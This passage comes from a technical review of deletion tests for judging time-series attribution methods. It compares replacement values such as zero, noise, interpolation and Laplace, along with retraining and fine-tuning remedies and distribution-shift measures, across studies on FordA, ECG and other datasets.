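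The results also leave open what a good attribution should find. When Jang and colleagues repeated the MIMIC-III test with a CNN, masking the top 20% of ContraLSP's values left only 58.3% of predictions unchanged, against 87.4% for TIMING, so ContraLSP had evidently found values that the classifier needed. Yet its CPD after 50 deletions was only 0.132, against 1.173 for TIMING. Fifty values are only about 3% of a record, so part of the contrast may arise because the two tests remove different amounts of data. But CPD also gives equal credit for evidence for and against the prediction, and Jang and colleagues acknowledge that users typically want to know what supported it. A signed ranking in a MoRF and LeRF test suits that purpose better. The MoRF run deletes the supporting evidence first and the LeRF run deletes the opposing evidence first, so the two kinds of evidence do not cancel as long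 as they lie in different regions.

*TimeSliver* (2026) tests positive and negative attribution scores separately. For the positive scores, it retrains the model on only the time points that a method ranks highest and measures the model's accuracy. For the negative scores, it masks the 2% or 5% of points that a method marks as most strongly opposed to the predicted class. If the signs are right, the model's raw score for that class should go up.

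## What replaces the deleted values

A classifier trained on FordA takes a series of 500 values. If a deletion test cut out 12 of them, the series would be too short, and closing the gap would move every later value to an earlier position. The test therefore has to replace the deleted values with others. Any replacement destroys some of the information in the region, leaves some in place and often adds new information.

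### The main families

A series of nine values is enough to show the differences:

$$x = (-2,\ 0,\ 1,\ \mathbf{2},\ \mathbf{4},\ \mathbf{0},\ -1,\ -3,\ -1).$$

The series has a mean of zero, like most series in the UCR archive. The test deletes the peak in bold, which runs from step $j = 4$ to step $k = 6$. The rules below come from Šimić and colleagues, except for the moving average, which is a simple stand-in for their two smoothing filters.

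| Replacement method | Rule for step $i$ | New values |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | 0, 0, 0 |
| Sample mean | mean of the whole series | 0, 0, 0 |
| Subsequence mean | mean of the region | 2, 2, 2 |
| Padding | $x_{j-1}$ | 1, 1, 1 |
| Uniform noise | $a_i$, drawn between -1 and 1 | 0.6, -0.8, 0.2 |
| Uniform noise at half strength | $0.5x_i + 0.5a_i$ | 1.3, 1.6, 0.1 |
| Inverse | $\max(x) - x_i$ | 2, 0, 4 |
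| Swap | $x_{j+k-i}$ | 0, 4, 2 |
| Laplace | $x_{i-1} - 2x_i + x_{i+1}$ | 1, -6, 3 |
| Moving average | $(x_{i-1} + x_i + x_{i+1})/3$ | 2.3, 2, 1 |
| Linear interpolation | straight line from $x_{j-1}$ to $x_{k+1}$ | 0.5, 0, -0.5 |
| Cubic interpolation | cubic curve through three values before the gap and one after | 1.2, 0.8, 0 |
| Left neighbour window | copy of the preceding stretch | -2, 0, 1 |
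| Right neighbour window | copy of the following stretch | -1, -3, -1 |

*Constants* flatten the region. Zero removes its level as well as its shape, and so does the sample mean in a z-normalised series, where it equals zero. The subsequence mean keeps the level, so the output of a classifier that relies only on whether the engine is loud at that point may not change. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) describes a similar effect in images. Filling each segment with its own average colour removed less information than filling them all with one fixed colour, and the difference grew as the segments became smaller, because a small segment is nearly uniform and its average almost reproduces it.

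Zero isn't always the most effective constant either. Baer and colleagues tried nine constants between -2 and 2, and on FordB with InceptionTime the gaps between the LeRF and MoRF curves were largest at around 0.5.

*Noise* at full strength removes the original values but adds rapid fluctuations that a smooth series doesn't have. At half strength, the original shape remains at half its height. Baer and colleagues draw their noise from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the series, so the noise has a realistic range but no continuity between time steps.

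Šimić and colleagues also class inverse, swap and Laplace as noise, although none of them is random. Inverse turns the region upside down and shifts it upwards, so a time step at the average level takes the maximum value of the series. Swap reverses the order of the values in the region, so it leaves a symmetrical pulse unchanged.

Laplace replaces each deleted value with a measure of how sharply the series bends at that step. This measure is large for the jagged example above, but on smooth data the method is almost the same as replacing values with zero. It inverts waves and changes their height, shrinking a wave that repeats every 50 steps to 1.6% of its original height and doubling the height of one that repeats every four steps.

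*Smoothing* does the opposite, removing fast fluctuations and keeping the trend. Šimić and colleagues use a Gaussian blur with a width of five steps and a Savitzky–Golay filter, which fits a cubic curve to each stretch of 21 steps. The blur reduces the height of a wave that repeats every 20 steps by 71%, but reduces one that repeats every 50 steps by only 18%.

*Interpolation* replaces the deleted values with a line or curve that joins the two ends of the gap without a jump. If the original values rose steadily across the gap, a straight line restores them and the deletion has no effect. Quadratic and cubic curves also continue the slope at the edges, so they can restore more complicated trends.

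*Neighbouring windows* replace the deleted values with real measurements copied from an adjacent part of the same series. The replacement has a realistic texture, but there is often a jump where the copy begins or ends. In a periodic signal, the neighbour may contain the same pattern as the deleted region. Some variants take half the values from each side. Others compare both neighbours with the original and copy either the more similar or the less similar one. They measure similarity with dynamic time warping, a distance that allows one series to stretch in time to match another.

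A more ambitious approach estimates which values are likely given the rest of the input. Sarpong and Commey describe Prediction Difference Analysis, an attribution method for images that averages the classifier's output over such values. This approach needs a model of the data's distribution. Neither of the two large time-series comparisons described below included it.

### Sixteen methods on three datasets

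Schlegel and Keim compared 16 replacement methods in 2023. Nine changed individual time steps and seven changed stretches spanning 10% of the series. The substitutes were zero, various means, the dataset's maximum and minimum, inverse values, random values and extreme values outside the normal range. They trained small CNNs on FordA, FordB and ElectricDevices and computed attributions with seven methods. They then replaced more and more of each series, from the top 1% of attributions to the top 75%, and counted the series whose predicted class changed along the way.

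| Dataset | Series | Most changed labels | Attribution method | Replacement method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FordA | 3,601 | 2,088 (58%) | Saliency | Extreme low value, stretches |
| FordB | 3,636 | 3,472 (95%) | KernelSHAP | Zero, stretches |
| ElectricDevices | 8,926 | 8,906 (99.8%) | KernelSHAP | Dataset maximum, single steps |

Baer and colleagues summarise this experiment by saying that on most datasets no more than 60% of samples changed label, whatever the replacement method. The counts support this only for FordA, because on the other two datasets the best combinations changed nearly every label.

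The choice of substitute also affected which attribution method changed the most labels. On FordA, it was occlusion when zeros replaced single time steps, and saliency when extreme low values replaced stretches. The width of the replacement mattered too. With KernelSHAP on FordB, zeros changed 1,777 labels when they replaced single steps and 3,472 when they replaced stretches. Schlegel and Keim concluded that one replacement method is not enough to compare attribution methods, and recommended combining the results of several.

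But their counts are a crude measure of faithfulness. With the nine single-step methods on FordA, every attribution method except occlusion changed between 1,743 and 1,746 labels. If the total depended much on the ranking, such different rankings would be unlikely to produce nearly the same total. The classifier probably assigns any heavily altered series to one class, so almost every series from the other class eventually changes its label. The classifiers were also weak, with test accuracies of 89%, 70% and 64%, and Schlegel and Keim ran the tests on the training series. There were also effectively fewer than 16 different methods, because the two versions of "local mean" gave exactly the same counts as the corresponding versions of zero for all seven attribution methods on all three datasets.

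### Twenty-three methods on five datasets

The 2025 comparison by Šimić and colleagues was much larger. It covered five datasets (including the two fetal heart sets, ECG1 and ECG2 for short), five architectures with five trained copies each, twelve sets of attributions and 23 replacement methods. They ran every test with regions of 2.5% and of 10%. The 23 methods included those in the table of formulas, as well as weaker noise, further forms of interpolation, and two extreme values that served as deliberately bad examples.

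Šimić and colleagues judged each replacement method by CMI_max, the highest CMI that any attribution method reached with it. Laplace, sample mean and zero scored highest on average across all datasets, architectures and region sizes. Inverse was not significantly worse, but they don't recommend it because it did very badly in some settings. The two smoothing filters scored lowest, level with the extreme values or below them. This makes sense if most classifiers rely on the trends that smoothing preserves. The blur did better on FordA and FordB, where the symptom may lie in the fast vibrations that blurring removes. Strong noise generally worked better than weak noise.

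Using all three recommended methods in a benchmark adds little over using one. Zero and sample mean have identical scores, and Laplace's are often very close, as its effect on smooth waves would suggest. For Inception on ECG1, zero has a CMI_max of 0.7155 and Laplace has 0.7136.

The best method in a particular setting is often a different one. The figures below are averages over the five trained copies.

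| Dataset | Architecture | Region size | Highest CMI_max values | Average of all 23 methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FordA | ResNet | 2.5% | Linear interpolation 0.453, padding 0.435, swap 0.428 | 0.33 |
| FordB | ResNet | 2.5% | Subsequence mean 0.526, zero and sample mean 0.503 | 0.37 |
| Wafer | ResNet | 2.5% | Laplace 0.460, zero and sample mean 0.398 | 0.19 |
| ECG1 | ResNet | 2.5% | Left neighbour window 0.813, less similar neighbour 0.775 | 0.50 |
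| ECG1 | Inception | 2.5% | Zero and sample mean 0.716, Laplace 0.714 | 0.44 |
| ECG1 | Inception | 10% | Cubic interpolation 0.621, swap 0.599, zero 0.503 | 0.34 |

Šimić and colleagues suggest that different substitutes worked best on FordB than on FordA because the noise in FordB led the networks to rely on different features. The difference between ResNet and Inception on ECG1 is more surprising, because both are CNNs and reach about 95% accuracy on the same data. Šimić and colleagues suspect that the two networks detect the classes differently because their filter lengths differ. They also found that the substitutes ranked differently for the two classes of FordA.

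Some of these differences are too small to trust. On FordB, the subsequence mean scores 0.023 higher than zero, but the standard deviations between trained copies are 0.036 and 0.058. On Wafer, the standard deviation for Laplace is 0.16. The gap between good and bad methods is much clearer. On one FordA ResNet, 14 methods reached a CMI_max between 0.377 and 0.451, while the rest, including noise, inverse, and quadratic and cubic interpolation, stayed below 0.24. Compared with padding on this network, CMI_max was 0.05 lower with zero and 0.22 lower with uniform noise.

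Šimić and colleagues also conclude from the ECG1 result that if the best substitute depends on what a network has learned, a generative model trained only on the data may not produce good substitutes either. This conjecture is reasonable, but they tested no generative model and list the comparison as future work.

For practical use, they recommend Laplace and either zero or the sample mean, together with a few very different methods. In a worked example with accelerometer recordings of epileptic seizures, they chose zero, Laplace, uniform noise, padding and Gaussian blur. Some newer evaluations still use only one substitute. *NVExplain* (2026), which introduces a method for explaining forecasts, tests faithfulness by replacing the top-ranked past values with the dataset mean.

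### Region size

With regions of 10%, CMI_max was lower for almost every replacement method. It fell by an average of 0.039 for the LSTMs and by between 0.079 and 0.095 for the other architectures. The drop varied more across datasets than across architectures. The best method's CMI_max fell by about 0.32 on FordA and 0.22 on FordB, but only by 0.04 to 0.06 on the other three datasets.

The ranking of the replacement methods also changed with region size. Neighbouring windows were the best substitutes on FordA with small regions, but their CMI_max dropped by 0.32 with large ones, and Šimić and colleagues advise against using them there. Cubic interpolation improved with large regions, by 0.25 on ECG1 and 0.21 on ECG2. One possible reason is that a smooth curve can restore most of a heartbeat across a short gap but not a long one, so little information is removed unless the gap is long.

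Šimić and colleagues recommend small regions because they yield higher scores. A better argument is that small regions test a finer ranking. A higher score doesn't make the test more accurate, since DDS also depends on how the evidence is spread along the series. In the earlier example, a perfect ranking of five equally important regions out of 40 has a normalised DDS of 0.69. If the regions are enlarged to 10% of the series and each of the five falls in a different one, a perfect ranking scores only 0.33, because each of those large regions contains just one fifth of the evidence. If the five are adjacent, so that one large region contains four of them and the next contains the fifth, it scores 0.89. The steep fall on FordA may therefore mean that the evidence for an engine symptom is scattered across the recording.

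Region size made little difference to how the attribution methods ranked, except that GradCAM overtook feature ablation to rank first among the methods for CNNs when the regions were large. This change in GradCAM's rank was statistically significant. Šimić and colleagues attribute it to GradCAM's blurry heatmaps, which capture broad areas of importance well. Averaging over 50 time steps loses little of a smooth heatmap but can flatten a few sharp peaks. A benchmark that uses only large regions therefore favours methods with coarse output, whether or not the classifier relies on broad areas.

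### Judging a substitute by its scores

CMI_max makes the evaluation partly circular. The replacement method is used to test the attribution methods, but their scores then determine whether the replacement method was suitable. On the FordA ResNet, for example, padding's CMI_max of 0.45 is feature ablation's score. If the study had left out feature ablation, padding's CMI_max would have been DeepLIFT's 0.34, with the same padding and the same network.

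This can penalise a substitute for exposing an error in the attribution. Suppose a classifier recognises a fault by a loud burst followed by a quiet stretch of zeros, and needs both. Feature ablation with a zero baseline gives the burst a high score and the quiet stretch a score of zero. If the test also uses zeros, the MoRF run deletes the burst first and the prediction collapses. The LeRF run replaces the quiet stretch with identical values and the prediction doesn't change, so the attribution looks perfect. If the test uses noise, deleting the quiet stretch destroys the prediction in the LeRF run as well, and the gap between the curves disappears. The noise result is the correct one, because feature ablation overlooked half the evidence. But if the other attribution methods overlook it too, CMI_max will be high for zeros and low for noise, and noise will be rated the unsuitable substitute.

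The circularity also affects the final ranking of attribution methods, because Šimić and colleagues weight each replacement method's results by its squared CMI_max. On the FordA ResNet, CMI_max is 0.4008 for zero and 0.2297 for uniform noise, so results from replacing values with zero would count about three times as much as results from replacing them with uniform noise.

CMI_max is still useful for excluding substitutes that ruin every prediction, but it is much weaker evidence for choosing between substitutes that score reasonably well.

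Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, assessed substitutes for image classifiers without using any attribution method. They replaced patches of an image in random order and averaged the probability of the original class over the successive replacements. A high average means the classifier can still use the parts of the image that remain. By their measure of variation, the choice of substitute affected this average most, at 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of patches and 0.055 for the choice of model. The average avoids the circularity of judging substitutes with attribution methods, but it can't replace CMI_max on its own, because a substitute that changed nothing would get a perfect result.

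Blücher and colleagues also found that the ranking of attribution methods depends on the score used. They ranked six methods and a random control in 40 set-ups with different substitutes, numbers of patches and models. The MoRF order gave 17 different rankings and the LeRF order gave 23, so someone could pick a set-up that favours a particular method. The degradation score, which is the difference between the areas under the two curves, gave only seven rankings, and these differed mostly in the lower places.

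Results on time series are less reassuring. Baer and colleagues also used the degradation score. On Wafer, feature occlusion was the best of five attribution methods when zeros replaced the deleted values (0.138 on the ResNet and 0.278 on InceptionTime), but the worst when Gaussian noise replaced them (-0.164 and -0.204).

### The same substitute in the method and the test

Like feature occlusion, many newer attribution methods for time series compute their scores by replacing values. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) lists fixed baselines and generative models among the substitutes these methods use. A method may have an advantage if the test uses the same substitute.

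In one case the advantage is certain. Suppose occlusion uses the same regions and the same substitute as the deletion test. Its score $r_W$ for a region is then exactly the fall in the predicted probability when the test deletes that region first, so the opening readings are

$$M_1 = f(x) - \max_W r_W, \qquad L_1 = f(x) - \min_W r_W .$$

No other attribution method can have a lower MoRF reading or a higher LeRF reading after one deletion. That deletion accounts for 18% of the weight in DDS with regions of 2.5%, and 56% with regions of 10%. The guarantee doesn't cover later deletions, because the readings then depend on how the regions interact.

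The match is looser in the study by Šimić and colleagues. Captum's feature ablation replaces one time step at a time with zero by default, while the test replaces whole regions with 23 different substitutes. Feature ablation also scored highest on the FordA ResNet when padding was the substitute. It doesn't use padding, so a shared use of zero can't explain that result.

Other results on time series are suggestive but mixed. In Schlegel and Keim's experiment on FordA, occlusion changed the most labels with all six versions of zero and the mean, and the fewest with all ten other substitutes. A shared baseline would produce this pattern, because they took their attribution methods from Captum, where occlusion also uses zeros by default. On FordB and ElectricDevices, however, occlusion came last with every substitute, including zero. Baer and colleagues' results for Wafer are consistent with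 a shared baseline effect, but on FordA feature occlusion ranked first with Gaussian noise as well as with zeros.

None of these studies varied the attribution method's substitute independently of the test's. Blücher and colleagues did this for images. They computed Shapley values for 25 patches per image with four different substitutes: the dataset's mean colour, a patch from a random training image, a colour taken from the image itself, and inpainting, which extends the surrounding pixels into the gap. They then ran the deletion test with each of the four. The table shows how much the two-sided score changed relative to using the same substitute in both the method and the test.

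| Substitute in the test | Shapley values with mean colour | With training image | With image colour | With inpainting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 0 | -0.001 | -0.011 | -0.044 |
| Training image | -0.065 | 0 | -0.061 | -0.072 |
| Image colour | -0.007 | +0.002 | 0 | -0.036 |
| Inpainting | -0.070 | -0.048 | -0.062 | 0 |

The matching substitute scored best in three of the four tests and trailed by less than 0.002 in the other. A mismatch lowered the score by between 0.001 and 0.072. In the test with inpainting, Shapley values scored 0.47 with the matching substitute and 0.40 with the worst one. Both scores were higher than the 0.35 for LRP, which replaces no values. Blücher and colleagues take this as reassurance that the choice of substitute doesn't dominate the benchmark.

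That holds for Shapley values, which had a comfortable lead, but a difference of 0.07 could easily reorder methods with closer scores. In Blücher and colleagues' comparison, the method most like feature ablation removes one patch at a time. It scored 0.33 with the matching substitute, slightly behind LRP despite any advantage the match gave it. They report no score for it with a mismatched substitute.

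No comparable experiment on time-series classifiers appears to exist. It would require computing feature ablation with several substitute values and testing each version with all the other substitutes. Without it, there is no way to tell how much of feature ablation's lead in tests that replace deleted values with zero comes from feature ablation using zero as well.

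## Inputs the classifier was never trained on

A classifier learns from complete series. A deletion test runs it on series with flat, noisy or copied patches, and a fall in the predicted probability is taken as evidence that the patches covered something important. The main objection is that the probability may fall only because the altered series looks unlike anything in the training data, a difference called distribution shift. Hooker and colleagues raised this objection against image benchmarks in 2019, as Turbé and colleagues recount.

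Suppose an engine's vibration is a smooth wave that repeats every 50 steps. After z-normalisation, neighbouring values never differ by more than 0.18. If the test replaces the 12 values around a peak with zeros, the series drops by about 1 in a single step and jumps back 12 steps later. Noise drawn between -1 and 1 avoids the flat stretch, but its neighbouring values differ by 0.67 on average, compared with 0.11 in the original wave. If a CNN has learned to recognise an engine symptom by abrupt changes, either replacement adds evidence for the symptom wherever it is placed. The probability of "no symptom" then falls sharply even if the original values were irrelevant.

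The user wants to know why the network classified the original recording as it did, and that recording contained no such jumps. The test may therefore not answer the user's question, even if it correctly measures how the network responds to the patch.

### What the gap between the curves misses

On the FordA ResNet, CMI correctly fell to zero when extreme values (plus and minus 100 times the largest magnitude in the series) replaced the deleted ones. But the same replacements did very well elsewhere in the experiments by Šimić and colleagues. For the multilayer networks (MLPs), their average CMI_max across datasets was very high, although it varied a lot. On Wafer, averaged over all the architectures, the extreme-value, inverse and full-strength noise replacements all scored higher than the zero, sample-mean and Laplace replacements. Šimić and colleagues conclude that drastic replacements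 suit anomaly detection. They suspect that the MLPs had overfitted and that the extreme values exploited a spurious correlation, but they did not test this.

A poor attribution method can earn a high score if the test replaces values with absurd ones. Suppose a classifier multiplies each value by its own weight and adds up the results to get the log-odds of the predicted class, which are 2, a probability of 88%. Two values are 3, the largest in the series, and have weights of 0.01 and -0.01. They contribute only 0.03 and -0.03, so they hardly matter, but a poor method ranks the one with the positive weight first and the other last. If the test replaces the first with -300, the probability falls to 26%. If it replaces the last with -300 instead, the probability rises to 99%. The test therefore scores the ranking highly, even though neither value mattered to the original prediction.

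Deleting the first value lowers the log-odds to -1.03 and the probability to 26%. Deleting the other value raises the log-odds to 5.03 and the probability to 99%. The two probabilities then differ by 0.73 after a single deletion, so the ranking looks excellent. With +300, the order of the curves reverses, but CMI stays high because it doesn't depend on the sign.

The two curves can therefore miss a bad replacement whose effect depends on position. Extreme values may be unsuitable for Wafer even if their CMI_max there is high. Weighting by squared CMI_max then gives such a replacement a large influence on the final ranking of attribution methods. Researchers can avoid the worst cases by keeping replacement values within the range of the training data, but zeros and moderate noise lie within that range and still create jumps.

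### Retraining on the altered data

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("RemOve And Retrain") as a remedy. The experimenter computes attributions for the training and test series, deletes the top-ranked values from both, and trains a new classifier on the altered training set. If the new classifier is much less accurate on the altered test set, the deleted values were informative. Because this classifier was trained on similarly altered series, the alterations are not unfamiliar inputs. TimeSliver's test of positive scores also retrains a classifier, but keeps only the highest-ranked time points.

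Turbé and colleagues object that the new classifier may use different time steps from the old one. Suppose every faulty engine produces two pulses and the original classifier uses only the first. A faithful attribution method marks the first pulse, and ROAR deletes it. The new classifier learns to use the second pulse and is just as accurate, so the faithful method appears to have failed. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged this limitation: ROAR has measured how much redundant information the dataset holds.

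Retraining can also let the network learn the class from the pattern of deletions, a problem that Rong and colleagues identified and *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) describes. If an attribution method marks early steps in faulty engines and late steps in healthy ones, the new network can classify them by the position of the deleted steps alone. Accuracy then stays high even though the deletions removed all the original evidence. ROAR also takes a lot of computation, since it needs a new model for each attribution method.

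### Training with noise from the start

Turbé and colleagues avoid retraining by training the classifier on partly corrupted series from the start. For each training batch, they randomly choose how much of each series to corrupt, between 0 and 80%, and a block length between 1 and 7 steps. They overwrite blocks of that length with noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which matches the normalised data. The deletion test uses the same noise. They chose the 80% limit because attribution methods rarely gave positive scores to more than that share of a series.

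The test replaces only time steps with positive attributions. One run starts with the highest scores and the other with the lowest positive scores, and both continue in stages until they have replaced every positive step. Unlike LeRF, the second run never deletes steps with negative scores. The measured quantity is the relative fall in the predicted probability $S$:

$$\tilde S(\bar x)=\frac{S(x)-S(\bar x)}{S(x)},$$

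where $\bar x$ is the altered series. Turbé and colleagues plot this fall against $\tilde N$, the share of the whole series replaced, and take the area under the curve:

$$\mathrm{AUC}\tilde S=\int_0^1 \tilde S\, d\tilde N .$$

For the run that starts at the top, they extend the curve horizontally from its last reading to $\tilde N = 1$. The resulting score, AUCS, is higher for methods that achieve a large fall with few time steps. If a method marks 10% of the steps and the fall grows steadily to 0.9 as the test replaces them, its AUCS is 0.855. A method that needs 60% of the steps for the same fall scores 0.63.

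The second score, F1S, combines the two runs:

$$F1\tilde S=\frac{\mathrm{AUC}\tilde S_{\text{top}}\,(1-\mathrm{AUC}\tilde S_{\text{bottom}})}{\mathrm{AUC}\tilde S_{\text{top}}+(1-\mathrm{AUC}\tilde S_{\text{bottom}})} .$$

Turbé and colleagues call this a harmonic mean, but the formula lacks the usual factor of 2, so its maximum is 0.5. The score also has no fixed value for random attributions. If both areas are 0.3, the formula gives 0.21, whereas DS is zero.

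The study used three datasets, including FordA and a set of 6,877 electrocardiograms, each reduced to an average heartbeat on 12 leads. For the electrocardiograms, the classifier had to detect right bundle branch block, a conduction fault present in 1,857 of them.

The third dataset is synthetic, with six channels of 500 steps. Every channel contains a slow sine wave. Two randomly chosen channels also contain a faster wave lasting 100 steps, with a frequency between 10 and 50, and some of the other channels contain square waves as distractors. The class depends on whether the two fast frequencies add up to at least 60. The network therefore has to recognise patterns over time and combine two channels, and it can't rely on something static such as the average level.

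Turbé and colleagues trained a CNN, a transformer and a Bi-LSTM, which reads the series in both directions. They compared six attribution methods against random scores. Shapley Value Sampling, which estimates Shapley values from random orderings of the time steps, was the slowest. DeepLIFT SHAP averages DeepLIFT over several reference series. Each cell below gives AUCS on the synthetic data, FordA and the electrocardiograms, in that order.

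| Attribution method | Bi-LSTM | CNN | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley Value Sampling | 0.554 / 0.380 / 0.348 | 0.757 / 0.499 / 0.341 | 0.943 / 0.650 / 0.619 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.480 / 0.364 / 0.326 | 0.659 / 0.485 / 0.313 | 0.929 / 0.438 / 0.581 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.392 / 0.283 / 0.262 | 0.673 / 0.419 / 0.357 | 0.943 / 0.382 / 0.584 |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 0.439 / 0.296 / 0.156 | 0.717 / 0.487 / 0.465 | 0.800 / 0.330 / 0.539 |
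| DeepLIFT | 0.381 / 0.248 / 0.165 | 0.626 / 0.483 / 0.280 | 0.652 / 0.309 / 0.441 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.291 / 0.207 / 0.099 | 0.335 / 0.247 / 0.025 | 0.362 / 0.272 / 0.150 |
| Random scores | 0.302 / 0.181 / 0.088 | 0.312 / 0.214 / 0.047 | 0.407 / 0.248 / 0.156 |

Shapley Value Sampling had the highest AUCS in eight of the nine settings, including one tie. It also had the highest F1S on the Bi-LSTM and the transformer, while DeepLIFT SHAP had the highest F1S on the CNN for all three datasets. In Turbé and colleagues' table, KernelSHAP scored below random in four settings, which contradicts their statement that deleting the top-ranked steps always caused a larger fall than deleting random ones.

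Turbé and colleagues also checked whether the sizes of the attributions were right, not just their order. Replacing steps that hold 30% of the total positive attribution should cause 30% of the fall in score that comes from replacing all the positive steps. No method met this standard, so they advise treating attributions as a ranking. But the standard is too strict when evidence is redundant. On the toy classifier with two pulses, Integrated Gradients splits the credit equally between the pulses, but the score falls only when the second one is deleted.

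Training with noise makes the classifier familiar with the patches, but the training and test distributions are less alike than Turbé and colleagues suggest when they call them identical. When an attribution method works well, the test covers only the ten decisive steps of a series, which random noise will almost never do.

The fall in the original class's probability reflects more than lost information. The synthetic task has two balanced classes, so a network with no evidence left should give each a probability of about 0.5, a fall of half. The transformer's AUCS of 0.943 is possible only if the original class's probability soon dropped almost to zero, so the network must have switched confidently to the other class. This is probably because the test deletes the time steps that support the original class and keeps those that oppose it.

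Šimić and colleagues raise a more practical objection. A hospital that already uses a classifier wants to know which attribution method explains that classifier. It can't find out by training a new one with noise, because the new network may rely on different features. They also point out that the study used only one replacement method and that others may suit a given classifier better.

### Fine-tuning a copy

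For F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues briefly fine-tune a copy of the existing classifier on series from which they have deleted random values, up to a share $\beta$ of the total. The deletions don't depend on any attribution method, so they can't leak the class the way ROAR's can, and the same copy can be used to test every method in the comparison.

The test then deletes a random selection from the $s$ values with the highest attributions. It would normally delete a share $\alpha$ of them, but it never exceeds the limit used in fine-tuning. For a series with $N$ values, the share actually deleted is

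$$\alpha^{+}=\min\!\left(\alpha,\ \frac{\beta N}{s}\right).$$

If $N = 500$, $\beta = 0.05$, $s = 100$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the test deletes 25 values instead of 50. The score is the resulting loss of accuracy:

$$\mathrm{FFid}^{+}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\mathbf 1\{f^{r}(x_i)=y_i\}-P\big(f^{r}(\chi^{+}(x_i))=y_i\big)\Big].$$

Here $f^r$ is the fine-tuned copy, $y_i$ is the correct class and $\chi^+$ carries out the random deletion. The test repeats this deletion several times to estimate the probability. For a second score, $\mathrm{FFid}^-$, the test deletes from the remaining, lower-ranked values. A faithful method should have a high $\mathrm{FFid}^+$ and a low $\mathrm{FFid}^-$.

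The limit is also useful because it makes $\mathrm{FFid}^+$ peak near the true number of important values when an attribution method ranks those values at the top. For example, if 50 of the 500 values matter, all 25 deletions hit important values with $s = 50$, but only about half do with $s = 100$. Zheng and colleagues prove a version of this result for idealised data in which values fall into distinct tiers of influence.

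Checking the score itself requires attributions whose correct order is known. The check used Integrated Gradients attributions mixed with increasing amounts of random noise, on the assumption that more noise makes an explanation worse. A good score should rank the six resulting versions from least to most noisy. The classifier was an LSTM, and the two datasets were PAM, with 17 motion sensors and eight activities, and Boiler, with 20 measurements for detecting mechanical faults.

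The table shows the rank correlation with the correct order, signed so that 1 is always perfect. They repeated the test with $s$ ranging from 5% to 95% of the series in steps of 5%. The PAM figures average the correlations across these sizes, while the Boiler figures come from rankings that combine all the sizes.

| Test | PAM, high-ranked values deleted | PAM, low-ranked deleted | Boiler, high-ranked deleted | Boiler, low-ranked deleted |
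|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.22 |
| ROAR | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.36 |
| Random partial deletion, no fine-tuning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| F-Fidelity | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

On PAM, deleting fewer values at random was enough, and fine-tuning brought no visible improvement. On Boiler, fine-tuning made a large difference, but only when the test deleted low-ranked values, because ordinary deletion was nearly perfect for high-ranked ones. This fits the objection about distribution shift, since deleting everything except a small explanation produces a series very unlike the training data.

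The older tests did worse on photographs. With GradCAM explanations on one image collection, ROAR put the versions in almost exactly the wrong order when it deleted high-ranked pixels. Its correlation was -0.99 on the same scale, compared with -0.81 for ordinary deletion and 0.60 for F-Fidelity.

These experiments show that F-Fidelity can detect added noise, but not that it can choose correctly between methods that make different kinds of errors, such as Integrated Gradients and GradCAM. F-Fidelity also measures the accuracy of the fine-tuned copy, while the attributions describe the original network. Brief fine-tuning probably changes the network less than ROAR's complete retraining, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that the copy relies on the same evidence. The method also requires the network's weights and suitable training data, so it won't work for a classifier available only as an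 online service.

Before going to this trouble, Zheng and colleagues suggest a quick check of how much accuracy falls when random values are deleted. On their text classifiers, accuracy fell little, and ordinary deletion ranked the explanations almost perfectly. A large fall is harder to interpret, because the network may be mishandling the patches or may have lost evidence it uses.

### Measuring the distance from real data

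The experimenter can also measure how unusual the altered series are. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (August 2026) uses three measures.

*Kernel density estimation* places a smooth bump of probability on every real series and adds the bumps together. An altered series gets a high log-likelihood if it lies where many bumps overlap. *KL divergence* compares two distributions with densities $p$ and $q$ by averaging the logarithm of their ratio:

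$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\int p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,dx .$$

It is zero if the distributions are the same. *Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) needs a function $k$ that gives the similarity of two series. It compares the similarities within each set with those between the sets:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb E\,k(x,x')+\mathbb E\,k(z,z')-2\,\mathbb E\,k(x,z),$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are real series and $z$ and $z'$ are altered ones. It is also zero for identical distributions.

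The paper applied these measures to series that kept only the highlighted part. It filled the rest with zeros, the mean, random values drawn from the dataset, or the output of its own method, TimeX++, which trains a network to generate the series. The figures below are for two of the paper's four synthetic datasets.

| Dataset | Filling | Log-likelihood (higher is closer) | KL divergence (lower is closer) | MMD (lower is closer) |
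|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreqShapes | Zero | -36.7 | 0.144 | 0.077 |
| | Mean | -36.5 | 0.147 | 0.078 |
| | Random values | -53.9 | 0.289 | 0.024 |
| | Generated | -28.8 | 0.096 | 0.016 |
| SeqComb-UV | Zero | -90.1 | 0.399 | 0.167 |
| | Mean | -83.0 | 0.325 | 0.111 |
| | Random values | -100.1 | 0.498 | 0.009 |
| | Generated | -57.9 | 0.060 | 0.078 |

Generated series were closest to the real ones on every measure for three of the datasets. On SeqComb-UV, random values had a much lower MMD than generated series, even though they had the worst log-likelihood on all four datasets. This may be because random values have the right average and spread but no continuity, and MMD with a broad similarity function mostly reflects average and spread. A researcher who reported only MMD for SeqComb-UV could have concluded that random values were more realistic than generated series.

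A density estimate can rate a flat line as more typical than a genuine recording if its bumps are broad. The squared distance between a z-normalised series of $N$ steps and a flat line at zero is $N$, while the squared distance between two uncorrelated z-normalised series is $2N$, so each real series is closer to the flat line than to an unrelated real series. The paper's comparison also has no row for unaltered test series, so readers cannot tell how close to the data a replacement would have to be.

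None of the three measures depends on the classifier. A large change in a feature that the network doesn't use won't distort the test result, but a small jump may activate one of the network's filters and distort it.

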